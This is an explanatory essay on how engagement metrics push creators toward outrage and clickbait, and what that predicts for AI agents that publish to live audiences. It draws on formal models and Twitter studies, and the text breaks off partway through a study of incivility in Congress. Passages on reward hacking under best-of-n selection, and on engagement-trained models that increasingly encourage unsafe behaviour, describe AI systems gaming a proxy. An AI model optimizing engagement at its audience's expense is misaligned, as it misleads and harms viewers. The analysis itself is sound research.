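# What creators' adaptation to engagement metrics predicts about AI agents optimizing against live audiences

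## How engagement metrics reach the people and programs that make content

An engagement metric is a count of how an audience reacts to a piece of content: likes, shares, comments, clicks, minutes watched. People who publish online can see such counts within minutes, and for some of them the counts decide an income. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science have asked whether the counts change what people publish next, and in particular whether they push it toward anger and exaggeration. The question now extends to AI agents, programs built on a language model that take actions such as posting over many steps with little human direction. Some agents already publish to live audiences, and their operators can give them the same counts that human creators see. ("Creator", from here on, covers any person, organization or program that publishes to an audience and can see how the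 content performs.)

### From a post to a number and back

Take an invented cooking channel. Its owner, Mara, posts one video a week, and this week's is a lentil soup. The platform holds far more videos than any viewer could watch, so a ranking system, the software that decides what each user sees and in what order, has to choose. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the usual procedure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A fast filter cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates, a slower model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each, and the feed lists them roughly from the highest estimate down. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, write the quantity that Twitter estimated as a conditional probability:

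score(*i*, *c*) = P(user *c* engages with item *i* | the platform shows *i* to *c*)

Real systems predict several reactions at once. The code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, released for its main feed predicts fifteen, including likes, replies, reposts, blocks and reports. It multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the products, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the company then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, finds X's code less transparent than it looks because it leaves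 the selection to a trained model, whereas earlier versions showed particular preferences openly.

Viewers then watch the soup video, like it or scroll past, and the platform logs what they do. Mara sees the counts on a dashboard. The counts also affect how many people see the video, because the ranking model uses a post's reactions so far to predict the next ones, and small advantages compound. An account's most viewed video draws on average 64 times the views of its median video on TikTok, and 40 times on YouTube. The counts also affect how much creators earn. YouTube divides a pool of subscription revenue among creators by watch time and views, and from February 2027 a channel will need 10 million qualified views in 90 days to share in the ad and subscription revenue from its short videos.

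### Reward, imitation and selection

Mara usually gets about 3,000 views with titles like "Lentil soup in 30 minutes". One week she tries "You are ruining your lentils" and gets 9,000. If she scolds more often afterwards because of that number, she has adapted to the feedback. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), treat this as reinforcement learning, in which behavior shifts with the reward that followed it. In that theory, people learn from rewards that surprise them. The researchers calculated surprise as the gap between one day's feedback and the average of the seven days before. Mara would therefore learn a lot from 9,000 views the first time, but almost nothing once she had come to expect them.

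She could also have started scolding without ever having had a hit. If every cooking channel in her feed scolds, she may assume that is how people title cooking videos. Brady and colleagues call this norm learning. They expected it to interact with learning from reward, since people who can see what works for others have less need for trial and error. They found signs of both processes in their Twitter data.

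Selection can make a style more common even if no creator changes. Suppose that 20 of 100 cooking channels scold and the other 80 are gentle, and that none ever changes its style. The scolding channels get more views. Over a year, half of the gentle channels give up for lack of an audience, but only two of the scolding ones do. Scolding channels then make up 18 of the remaining 58, or 31 percent, up from 20 percent.

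Creators and publishers also use engagement metrics to choose between drafts. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a tool that tests up to three of a creator's titles or thumbnails on viewers over the same period and keeps the one with the most watch time. The publisher Upworthy ran similar tests a decade ago, using clicks as the measure. *LOLA* (2024), a study of algorithms for such tests, reports an average of 4.37 headlines per article in Upworthy's experiments.

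Adaptation, norm learning and selection could each explain a rise in the average level of outrage on a platform. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow the same creators over time. If creators are adapting, their outrage changes with the feedback on their own posts. If they are learning norms, it changes with how much outrage their neighbors in the network express. Under pure selection, each creator's outrage stays the same, and the average rises because the mix of creators changes.

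How well a post does also depends partly on luck. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a 2016 study whose best model explained no more than half of the variance in retweet counts. Adding a tweet's content hardly improved the predictions once the model included information about the sender. Mara's 9,000 views may have been luck, and a creator who learns only from her own past posts will learn slowly and sometimes draw false conclusions about what works. Commercial creators cope by publishing more, even at lower quality, so that at least a few videos catch on each month. A program can do this easily, whereas Mara has to give up her evenings.

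### How the signal gets into an AI agent

Suppose Mara has an AI agent write the titles. The view counts can reach it through its prompt, its training, or a person who chooses among its drafts.

The simplest arrangement pastes past results into the text that the model reads before it writes. *AI-Gram* (2026) describes a live image-sharing network on which every account is an agent and people can only like. Before acting, each agent receives its own recent posts and the likes, comments and follows that have come in. Longer-running agents keep a memory. In the notation of the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the update is

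*M*(*t*+1) = *U*(*M*(*t*), *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

so the new memory depends on the old one, the latest input *x*, the action *a*, the response of the environment *o* and any reward-like signal *r*. The next action depends in turn on what the agent reads back. The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay as they were.

Researchers disagree about whether a model learns from the scores in such a prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models their previous answers, each with a numerical reward. The answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science tasks, and performance dropped without the rewards. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can take place within the prompt. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the past attempts but inverted, randomized or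 deleted the scores, and the improvement stayed nearly the same. In a further test, only 14 of 360 pairings of a coding problem and a model showed gains that depended on correct scores. Seeing its old attempts roughly doubled how often a model reproduced one of them, from 16.3 to 34.3 percent. It copied bad attempts as well as good ones, and correct scores shifted the copying only slightly toward the good ones.

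The two teams contradict each other on what happens without rewards, and neither tested social media posts. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models, mostly on code, which either passes its tests or fails them. A stronger model writing titles could well behave differently. Even if they are right that the model mostly copies, a prompt can still carry the audience's feedback if something filters the memory first. *From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026) builds simulated social media users whose long-term memory keeps only content with high engagement scores. A model that imitates the posts in such a memory will drift toward popular ones without using any numbers. Without the filter, copying would look like inertia, which is roughly what *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found on Moltbook, a network of AI agents.

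Training changes a model's parameters, so the learned behavior can remain even when the model is no longer shown engagement counts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write competing messages and used another language model to simulate the customers, voters or readers choosing between them. They discarded the losing message and adjusted the first model's parameters to make the winner more probable, by minimizing −log π(winner | topic), where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Real users can also supply the training signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports 15 rounds of improving a chat model for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

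Training can also supply knowledge that the model lacked. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked a small model which of two Upworthy headlines it would click. Its answer matched the readers' choice 53.7 percent of the time, little better than chance. After training on click records, the same model reached 86.5 percent. The much larger Opus 5.5 reached 72.1 percent without that training. Before training, the small model favored headlines phrased as questions, although these lower clicks. An agent that relies on its own idea of what engages people may therefore pursue the wrong features until it learns from real engagement counts.

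Selection from outside does not change the agent. The owner or another program requests many drafts, scores each one and publishes the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-*n*. The score can come from a live test or from a reward model, which is trained to predict how well an output would do. Suppose one in ten of the agent's titles has a scolding tone, and those titles always outscore the rest. The chance of publishing a scolding title is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10 percent with one draft, 27 percent with three and 88 percent with twenty. Real scores are noisier, so the chance would rise more slowly as *n* grows.

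Only training requires the agent to learn in the strict sense of changing its parameters. Feedback in a prompt requires the model to respond to what it reads, perhaps just by copying it, and best-of-*n* does not require the model to see any feedback. An inspector who examined the parameters and prompt of Mara's agent would find nothing wrong, even as the channel's titles grew steadily harsher.

### Why the count and the goal come apart

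Mara would like her viewers to eat better, or at least to be glad they watched, but nobody can measure that for each video. Mummalaneni and colleagues note that platforms typically cannot observe what a user gets out of a post, so many use engagement as a proxy. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the thing you want. Engagement is a convenient proxy because the platform collects data on it every time it shows a post.

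The proxy can mislead even before anyone tries to exploit it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of ads that show toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts a success and doesn't record the others' disgust. Readers may also click on clickbait they dislike.

Optimization widens the gap between a proxy score and actual quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyze best-of-*n*, which selects the draft with the highest proxy score from *n* drafts, using a separate true reward to represent actual quality. The draft with the highest proxy score tends to be one whose score overstates its quality. They call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the top bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

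Overestimating usefulness would not by itself make the titles less useful. If a title's clicks are the sum of its usefulness and its provocation, and the two are unrelated, choosing the most-clicked title still raises usefulness on average, but by less than it raises clicks. For usefulness to fall, more provocative titles have to tend to be less useful, as when a title promises a trick that the recipe does not contain.

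Khalaf and colleagues prove, under conditions that best-of-*n* meets, that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as a common trend and treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Data are needed to determine which of these patterns social media posts follow, because the theorem allows all four.

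### Outrage, negativity, toxicity, falsehood, sensationalism

Studies of engagement measure different things, and a result about one may not hold for another. Moral outrage, as Brady and colleagues define it, combines a response to a perceived violation of one's own morals, emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting them punished. "Restaurants that pass off frozen pasta as fresh should lose their license" has all three. "My sourdough starter died and I miss it" is negative but contains no outrage. Toxicity concerns how one person treats another, as with insults or threats, and can appear even in a reply about salt. A false claim can be cheerful, such as "Lentils cure diabetes!" Sensationalism is exaggerated or emotionally heightened presentation meant to attract attention, and it need not be angry, as in "The only soup you will ever need."

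These distinctions show up in the measurements. On 26,000 tweets, the output of Brady and colleagues' outrage detector correlated only weakly with that of a negative-sentiment detector (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be full agreement). Social feedback predicted later outrage in both of their samples of users, but later negativity only in the more politically engaged sample. El and Zou score disinformation and the encouragement of unsafe behavior separately. When they trained one of their two models for social media engagement, unsafe encouragement went up and disinformation went down.

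### What would have to be true

Findings about people can predict what AI agents publish only if engagement counts reach the agent, or whoever picks its drafts, in a form that affects the output. The audience also has to reward the same things, which is plausible when people are reacting but much less so when other agents are. And the agent has to produce some outrage or exaggeration to begin with, since selection can only keep what is in the drafts. If safety training cut the scolding titles from one in ten to one in a thousand, the chance of publishing one from a set of twenty drafts would fall from 88 percent to 2 percent.

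The stronger prediction, that agents would shift further than people, also requires that agents respond more strongly to each count, collect feedback on many more posts, or lack human restraints such as reputation, shame and boredom.

The prediction for AI agents also depends on why the cooking channels became harsher. If each cook learned from her own numbers, the prediction requires agents to learn from theirs, and experiments by Kwon and colleagues cast doubt on whether agents do this when the feedback is in a prompt. If harsh channels simply outlasted gentle ones, agents wouldn't need to share any human psychology, because the same selection would act on any population of agents whose owners shut down the ones that draw no views.

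## What formal models predict when creators compete for engagement

Economists who model competition for attention usually assume that a creator knows what the audience rewards and publishes whatever will get the most attention given what rivals publish. This assumption fits Mara poorly, because she learns from a handful of noisy view counts and likes cooking for its own sake, but it may fit a program that someone runs only for the views. Leaving out learning lets a modeler work out where the competition would settle. The answer depends on what viewers do when a post annoys them.

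### Tricks that creators pay for with quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator make one item and choose two amounts. Quality, *q*, takes effort and pleases viewers. Tricks, *s*, such as a sensational headline, cost less and annoy them. Both raise engagement. In their main example (with some letters changed here):

viewer's benefit = *q* − *s*/*t* + *b*

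engagement = *q* + *s*

creator's cost = *q* + γ*s*, with γ at least 0 and below 1

Here *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, *b* is what a viewer gets from an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform recommends the most engaging item among those that leave the viewer no worse off than going elsewhere. A creator earns 1 if recommended and bears the cost of making the item either way, so the expected payoff is the chance of being recommended minus that cost.

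No single recipe can be best in this game. If a rival could predict Mara's next video exactly, he would make one that was slightly more engaging and win. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, creators therefore randomize. Suppose that all viewers have the same tolerance. A creator who wants engagement cheaply adds tricks until viewers are about to leave, and from then on adds just enough quality to keep them, so *q* is the larger of 0 and *s*/*t* − *b*. Let *C*(*s*) be the cost of *s* units of tricks plus the quality they require. With *P* creators, the probability that any one of them uses *s* or less is

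*C*(*s*)^(1/(*P* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of beating all *P* − 1 rivals is then exactly *C*(*s*), the cost of trying, so on average every creator breaks even.

Suppose there are two creators, tricks take no effort (γ = 0), viewers' tolerance is 1 and the baseline *b* is 0.5. Viewers then accept half a unit of tricks in an item with no quality, and one more unit of tricks for each unit of quality. Creators choose quality uniformly between 0 and 1 and always set tricks to quality plus 0.5. The winning item has an average quality of 0.67, but the viewer's benefit is always *q* − (*q* + 0.5) + 0.5, or zero. If the platform ranked by quality alone, viewers would get the same average quality without the tricks, for an average benefit of 1.17. If it recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to try, and viewers would get items with no quality and no tricks, for a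 benefit of 0.5.

Random recommendation serves viewers better than engagement ranking here, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that it always does in this example when viewers share one tolerance and *b* is positive. When *b* is zero or negative, neither method benefits viewers. The result does not extend to every audience. In a variant about watch time with two kinds of viewers, they construct cases where engagement ranking serves viewers better than random recommendation and others where it serves them worse. Engagement ranking does better when the two tolerances are close.

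Another of their theorems shows that, counterintuitively, viewers consume less quality as tricks take more effort. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the average quality of the winning item from 0.67 to 0.56, and at 0.5 it is down to 0.28. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort figuring out how to game them. This doesn't make easy clickbait good for viewers, because quality in this theorem means the effort viewers value before subtracting their annoyance. Their net benefit in the example is zero when tricks take no effort, which is when quality peaks, and about 0.01 when γ is 0.5.

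Ranking by engagement can also lower total engagement. Suppose viewers fall into *N* groups with well-separated tolerances. Each creator has to aim at one group, which is too small an audience to justify much effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which the average quality consumed is at most 1/*N*, compared with two thirds when the platform ranks by quality. With enough groups, total engagement is also lower than under quality ranking. However, no platform observes quality directly.

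The equilibrium also implies that tricks and quality rise together, because heavily baited items have to be good enough to keep people watching. The researchers tested this with a Twitter survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets in their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry readers thought the author was, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, and close to zero for nonpolitical tweets in chronological feeds. This is weak support, since likes are themselves an engagement metric and the same correlations would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

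We can model a program that makes videos for almost nothing by multiplying the cost function by one tenth and keeping tricks free. The formula then gives qualities from 0 to 10, with an average of 6.7 for the winner, and tricks again exceed quality by half a unit. The videos are ten times better, but the viewer's benefit is still zero because competition leads creators to offset every gain in quality with more tricks.

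With 100 creators instead of two, at the original costs, about 95 percent of items have less than a hundredth of the highest quality that anyone would choose. Yet every item has at least the half unit of tricks that viewers tolerate even when an item has no quality. Most of the supply would roughly resemble the output of content farms, with almost no substance and a moderate level of clickbait.

Two assumptions look weak for AI agents. The first is that each creator makes a single item. An agent can make thousands, and an owner with fifty accounts would not compete against himself as fifty strangers would. The second, more important assumption is that viewers know in advance how much an item will benefit them and refuse any that would leave them worse off. Only that refusal forces creators to add quality to their tricks. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality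 and audience selectivity* (2026) treats viewers' ability to tell good content from bad as a variable. In its model, good content survives only while audiences can still recognize it and creators still gain from the effort of making it. Anything that makes good items harder to identify brings a collapse in quality closer, and a flood of competent-looking drafts could have that effect.

### Engagement from people who object

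The models so far assume that an annoyed viewer leaves, but on a real feed many annoyed viewers stay and reply, and the reply counts as engagement. *Posting Politics* (2025), a doctoral dissertation in political science at Columbia University, adapts Anthony Downs's 1957 theory of party competition. In Downs's theory, two parties choose positions on a line, each voter picks the nearer one, and both parties end up in the middle. *Posting Politics* replaces the parties with two content producers who want reach, which they can get from two kinds of engagement. Concordant engagement comes from people whose views are very close to the content, and discordant engagement comes from people whose views are very far from it. If discordant engagement is common enough, the two producers move apart, even though neither they nor the population have polarized preferences.

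An invented example shows how this can happen. A hundred people hold opinions on some question, with 10 people at −2, 20 at −1, 40 at 0, 20 at +1 and 10 at +2. Two producers, who don't care about the question, each choose one position to post from. Each person likes the post nearer their own opinion, and people equally far from both posts split evenly. If only likes count, both producers post from 0 and get 50 likes each. A producer who moved to +2 would get only 20 likes, from the ten people there and half of the twenty at +1.

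Now suppose that people at least three steps from a post answer it angrily, and that each angry person is worth *d* likes, split between the two posts if both anger the same person. A post at 0 angers nobody, but a post at +2 angers the 30 people at −1 and −2. Moving there from the center therefore earns 20 + 30*d*, which is more than the 50 from staying if *d* is greater than 1. With *d* = 2, perhaps because an angry reader both comments and shares, the only stable arrangement has one producer at −2 and the other at +2, each with 110 units of engagement. When the rival is at +2, a post at −2 collects 50 likes and 60 units from anger, whereas a post at +1 would collect 90 likes but only 10 units from anger, for a total of 100. The audience is as moderate as before and the producers have no opinions. They stay at the extremes only because an angry reader counts for two likes.

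The dissertation supports its result with interviews with content creators, including media staffers for members of Congress. Interviews can show that some creators recognize the incentive, but they can't measure *d*, which depends partly on how a platform's ranking system weights a reply or a reshare against a like.

Cheaper drafts would not change which positions these producers prefer, because choosing a position is already free in my invented example. But they would let one operator post from both ends of the spectrum through two automated accounts, which a congressional office cannot do. In the example, that operator would choose the same two extremes, because the two accounts together collect 220 units there and only 100 in the middle. The assumption that each producer is tied to a single position and a single reputation therefore fails for agents.

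### Creators who value the backlash

A producer in the *Posting Politics* model welcomes angry replies because they add reach. People differ in this respect, and most of them find hostility discouraging. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, build the difference into a model in which every user reads and can also publish one post. Users belong to one of two ideological camps, and some of them are the kind of person whose posts are toxic. A reader's reaction to a post is

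−*a* × (author from the other camp) − (1 − *a*) × (post is toxic) + ε

where each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if not, *a* is the weight that readers put on ideology, and ε is a random taste between −1 and 1. Readers like the post if the total is at least 0 and respond negatively, for instance with a hostile comment, if it is −0.5 or lower. The author's utility is

survival × reach × (likes + ω × negative reactions) + a private motive

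and the author posts if it is positive. Survival is the chance that moderators leave the post up. Reach equals 1 minus the total supply of content, so every post leaves less attention for the rest. The weight ω states what a negative reaction is worth to the author.

In the basic model, ω, the value users place on a negative reaction relative to a like, is negative for everybody. Bao and Liu then make it positive for toxic users only, citing psychological research on trolls who enjoy provoking people. With equal camps (*a* = 0.5), no moderation and a reach of one half, a toxic post gets likes from 12.5 percent of those who see it and negative reactions from 62.5 percent. A toxic user then posts with probability 38 percent if a negative reaction hurts as much as a like pleases (ω = −1), and 69 percent if it pleases as much as a like (ω = 1). Bao and Liu prove that, in general, more toxic content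 survives when toxic users value negative engagement.

In this example, a civil post gets 37.5 percent likes and 37.5 percent negative reactions, for the same 75 percent total as the toxic post. The totals match for every value of *a* because toxicity turns likes into hostile reactions one for one. An agent that maximized the unweighted sum would therefore have no reason to prefer toxicity. But if negative reactions had twice the weight of likes, the toxic post would score 1.375 and the civil post 1.125. The exact tie results from Bao and Liu's assumption that tastes are evenly spread, and I would not expect it on a real platform. The dependence on the weights is more robust. A person's ω depends on temperament, while an agent's depends on the score set by its operator or the platform's formula.

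The main finding is that moderation can either encourage or discourage civil authors. Removing toxic posts frees up attention, so civil posts reach more people, including more who dislike the author's camp. With camps of 60 and 40 percent and ω = −1, removal encourages civil authors in both camps when *a* is below 0.42. Between 0.42 and about 0.62, it encourages those in the majority and discourages those in the minority, who face more opponents than allies. Above that range, it discourages both. The effects have the same direction when toxic users enjoy the backlash.

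Through its reach term, the model predicts that if automated accounts use nearly free drafts to push the supply of content toward its limit, the reach of every other post will go to zero and the audience's reactions will stop mattering to human authors. With only private motives left, people who dread hostility would post somewhat more than before, and people who enjoy it somewhat less. Real feeds do not share attention equally, so the effect would be uneven at best. Bao and Liu also allow only one post per user and treat toxicity as a fixed trait, and neither assumption holds for agents. Personality research may justify treating toxicity as fixed in people, but an operator can change an agent's tone with a sentence in its prompt.

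### Picking the best draft without learning anything

All the creators above choose their content with the audience in mind. A best-of-*n* script, which publishes the highest-scoring of *n* drafts, can shift its output toward outrage without considering the audience. The size of the shift depends on the number of drafts and on how strongly outrage correlates with the score.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. If outrage is linearly related to score with correlation ρ, a draft whose score is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected outrage ρ*z* standard deviations above average. The script's selection therefore shifts average outrage by ρ times as much as it shifts average engagement. All values below are in standard deviations from the mean of the drafts.

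| Drafts per post | Engagement score of the best | Outrage if ρ = 0.2 | Outrage if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.65 | −0.65 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. With a correlation of −0.2, the same procedure makes the output calmer by the same amount, and with zero it doesn't change outrage. If the correlation of 0.13 that Immorlica and colleagues found between anger and likes held among one agent's drafts, picking the best of 100 would add 0.33 standard deviations of anger. Their figure for nonpolitical tweets in ranked feeds, 0.05, would add 0.12. But correlations across tweets by different people may be a poor guide to drafts of the same post.

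A shift of half a standard deviation more than doubles the share of posts at the extreme end. With 100 drafts and ρ = 0.2, about 12 percent of published posts would express more outrage than 95 percent of the drafts, up from 5 percent with no selection.

The relevant correlation is between anger and the score used to choose among drafts. A reward model that underrates angry posts would pick calm ones even for an audience that loves anger. The standard deviation measures how much anger varies among the agent's own drafts, so half a standard deviation is a small difference if all of them are mild.

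Drafts that are easy to produce favor this kind of selection, but the returns diminish sharply. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 adds only 0.15 standard deviations of outrage. If an agent instead imitates its winners, writing the same 100 drafts in ten rounds of ten and centering each new batch on the previous winner, outrage rises by 0.31 standard deviations per round, or about 3.1 in total, provided that the spread and the correlation stay constant. They surely would not stay constant for long, because readers tire of a tone and drafts hit the limits of what the model will write. Still, the comparison suggests that an operator who feeds winners back into the prompt should worry more than one who generates a larger batch.

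### Human and AI creators in one market

The models above contain no AI, but others have human creators compete with generative AI for the same audience. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In the generalized model, human and AI content can coexist in a stable equilibrium.

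Later models add a choice of production method. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a creator can produce content of quality 1 by hand at cost *c*, or use AI at a fraction δ of that cost to produce content of quality *v*, which may be above or below 1. Higher quality brings more engagement. If income is proportional to quality, the creator will accept worse content whenever the saving outweighs the lost income. For example, if *c* is 10, δ is 0.1 and each unit of quality earns 20, AI content at 70 percent of human quality earns 6 less but costs 9 less to make. Other work deals more with money and data than with engagement. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025), creators decide whether to share their work with the platform's AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that compensation can leave a weaker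 creator with income from training data but no sales.

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, comes closest to the question of what AI does to the mix of content. Each creator can make one item of their own type by hand at a cost, take a free item from an AI model, or make nothing. The free item is a random draw from whatever the AI model tends to produce. An item earns

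(1 − the platform's cut) × (demand for its type ÷ supply of its type)^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1

so a crowded type pays less. Without intervention most creators adopt AI, some types flood the platform, others run short, and total engagement falls.

Suppose that 70 percent of a cooking audience wants quick dinners and 30 percent wants fermentation, while the AI model makes 90 percent dinners and 10 percent fermentation. Suppose also that *a* is one half and the platform takes no cut. If everyone used AI, a dinner video would earn 0.88, a fermentation video would earn 1.73, and the average AI video would earn 0.97. Someone who knows fermentation would do better making fermentation videos by hand, as long as the work cost less than about 0.77. Total engagement would be 3 percent lower than if the mix of videos matched demand exactly.

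In Chaimanowong's model, drafts already cost nothing, but outrage is not part of the model. AI oversupplies whatever kinds of posts it happens to make too often. If those were sensational posts, crowding would reduce what each one earned, a limit that is missing from the winner-take-all contest of Immorlica and colleagues. Human creators respond to this drop in earnings, but AI users in the model do not, because Chaimanowong assumes that they have little control over what the AI produces.

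That assumption fails for an agent that sees engagement counts. It would notice that fermentation gets twice as much engagement as dinners and make more of it. Supply would then move toward demand, which is the best possible outcome for the platform in this model. The same responsiveness leaves viewers with nothing in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, but here it would correct the mix of topics. The two results are compatible because "demand" in Chaimanowong's model means what people engage with. If people engage with outrage, a responsive agent will supply it until it meets that demand.

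## Records of what users and politicians posted after being rewarded

The formal models assume that creators respond to engagement. Researchers can check this with platform records by comparing the likes on a person's posts with what that person posted afterwards. Most studies measure how much engagement someone's angry or hateful posts received in one period and test whether it predicts how angry or hateful the same person's posts are in the next. The periods range from a single message to six months, and the results conflict.

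### Outrage on Twitter

Brady and colleagues collected the full tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half of the users had tweeted at least once about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The other half, whom the researchers expected to care less about politics, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane. The researchers registered their analysis plans for both groups in advance.

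A classifier trained on human-labeled tweets measured outrage on this scale. Ten raters, five liberal and five conservative, judged each of 16,000 tweets about Kavanaugh, and trained experts labeled 10,000 more about four other controversies. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 75 percent of tweets. It learned only from public controversies, so it may do worse on the rest of a person's tweet history, where outrage may be about personal matters.

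The main model predicts how many outraged tweets a user posts on a given day. In simplified form:

log(expected outraged tweets today) = *a* + *b* × (yesterday's feedback for outrage) + controls

Feedback means likes and shares. The controls cover how often the user tweets, the number of followers, links and media, how much outrage the user expressed in the past week and the feedback it received, and feedback on the user's other tweets. The last control matters because people tweet more of everything when they get more feedback.

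The estimate of *b* was 0.03 in the Kavanaugh group and 0.02 in the United group. Brady and colleagues interpret this as 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the day after feedback for outrage doubles. Someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day would post 10.2 or 10.3, which is about one extra every three to five days for as long as the doubled feedback lasts.

Outrage would keep rising by 3 percent a day only if feedback doubled every day. At that rate, ten outraged tweets a day would become about 485,000 after a year, but a user who started with five likes per outraged tweet would need more than 5 billion after just thirty doublings. If the likes per outraged tweet instead double once and stay doubled, outrage rises by 3 percent. The extra tweets bring in 3 percent more likes, which by the same rule raise outrage by another 0.13 percent, and the total increase levels off at about 3.1 percent.

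Brady and colleagues argue that the effect could still add up over time and across a network, and that it would be larger for public figures, whose feedback can jump by much more than double. If each doubling adds 2 to 3 percent, a hundredfold jump would add 14 to 22 percent. But their regression estimates the change from one day to the next, so the long-run total is a guess.

The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Reinforcement learning predicts this, since experienced users have less left to learn. If that is the reason, the study understates how much newcomers change. But the same pattern would appear if people who react strongly to feedback tend to quit early.

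The researchers also tested whether unexpected feedback matters, as the theory predicts. Feedback above the previous week's average predicted more outrage the next day in both groups, but feedback below it predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. People who responded only to above-average feedback would express more and more outrage. Brady and colleagues suggest this might happen because platforms display likes prominently but don't notify users about likes they didn't get. However, Jiang, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *Social approval and network homophily as motivators of online toxicity*, found that Twitter users became less toxic when they received less approval than expected, so the case for this one-way increase is weak.

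Feedback predicted negativity in general only in the Kavanaugh group, where the effect was about a third of the effect for outrage. This is some evidence that the main result does not just reflect bad moods, which would presumably affect every kind of negative tweet.

Users also expressed more outrage when the accounts in their networks were ideologically extreme, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own ideology. Feedback had less effect on outrage in such networks. Brady and colleagues take both results as signs of norm learning, which they had expected to make people rely less on likes. However, the researchers used ideology as a stand-in for outrage in the networks, because these contained more than 27 million accounts, too many to classify all their tweets. An angry person may also choose to follow extreme accounts. The researchers turned to laboratory experiments for evidence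 about causes.

### Incivility in Congress

Politicians might respond to likes less than ordinary users do, because they have reputations, staff and voters to think about. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 1.3 million original tweets that members of Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. It scored each tweet with Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose by 23 percent, from 11.8 to 14.5, though most tweets were still polite.

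Politicians' incivility scores rose by 0.33 points a year overall, and by 0.23 points once the researchers gave each politician a separate baseline. About 70 percent of the rise therefore occurred within individual accounts. The rest came from ruder politicians replacing more civil ones, or from gaps in the data, since Twitter supplied no more than 3,240 tweets per account.

Individual politicians could have become ruder on Twitter for many reasons. The general public's tweets also became 28 percent ruder, but adjusting for this hardly changed the politicians' trend. Floor speeches in Congress did not become ruder between 1995 and 2020, which suggests that something about Twitter was responsible.

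Rude tweets got more likes and retweets there. In the fitted model, a tweet with a score of 100 gets 8 times as many likes and 10 times as many retweets as a tweet with a score of 0, though few tweets score near the top of the scale. A difference of 10 points, about one standard deviation, corresponds to 23 percent more likes in the same model. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025), a preliminary paper, reports a difference of similar size between tweets that the same politician posted in the same week. Toxic tweets got about 17 percent more likes, or roughly 130 on top of an average of 750.

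The rudest tweets got 1.3 times as many likes as the most civil ones in 2009 and nearly 8 times as many in 2019. When Frimer and colleagues adjusted for this growing reward in likes, 74 percent of the rise in incivility disappeared, and when they adjusted for the growing reward in retweets, all of it did. This is weak evidence that politicians learned from the rewards, because any two quantities that rise together for ten years tend to account for each other statistically. Followers may also have developed a taste for rude tweets because politicians were writing more of them.

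A better test uses the ups and downs within each account. For every run of 50 tweets, the researchers calculated how steeply likes increased with incivility, and then used that slope to predict the next 50:

incivility of next 50 = *a* × incivility of last 50 + *b* × slope of likes on incivility in last 50 + error

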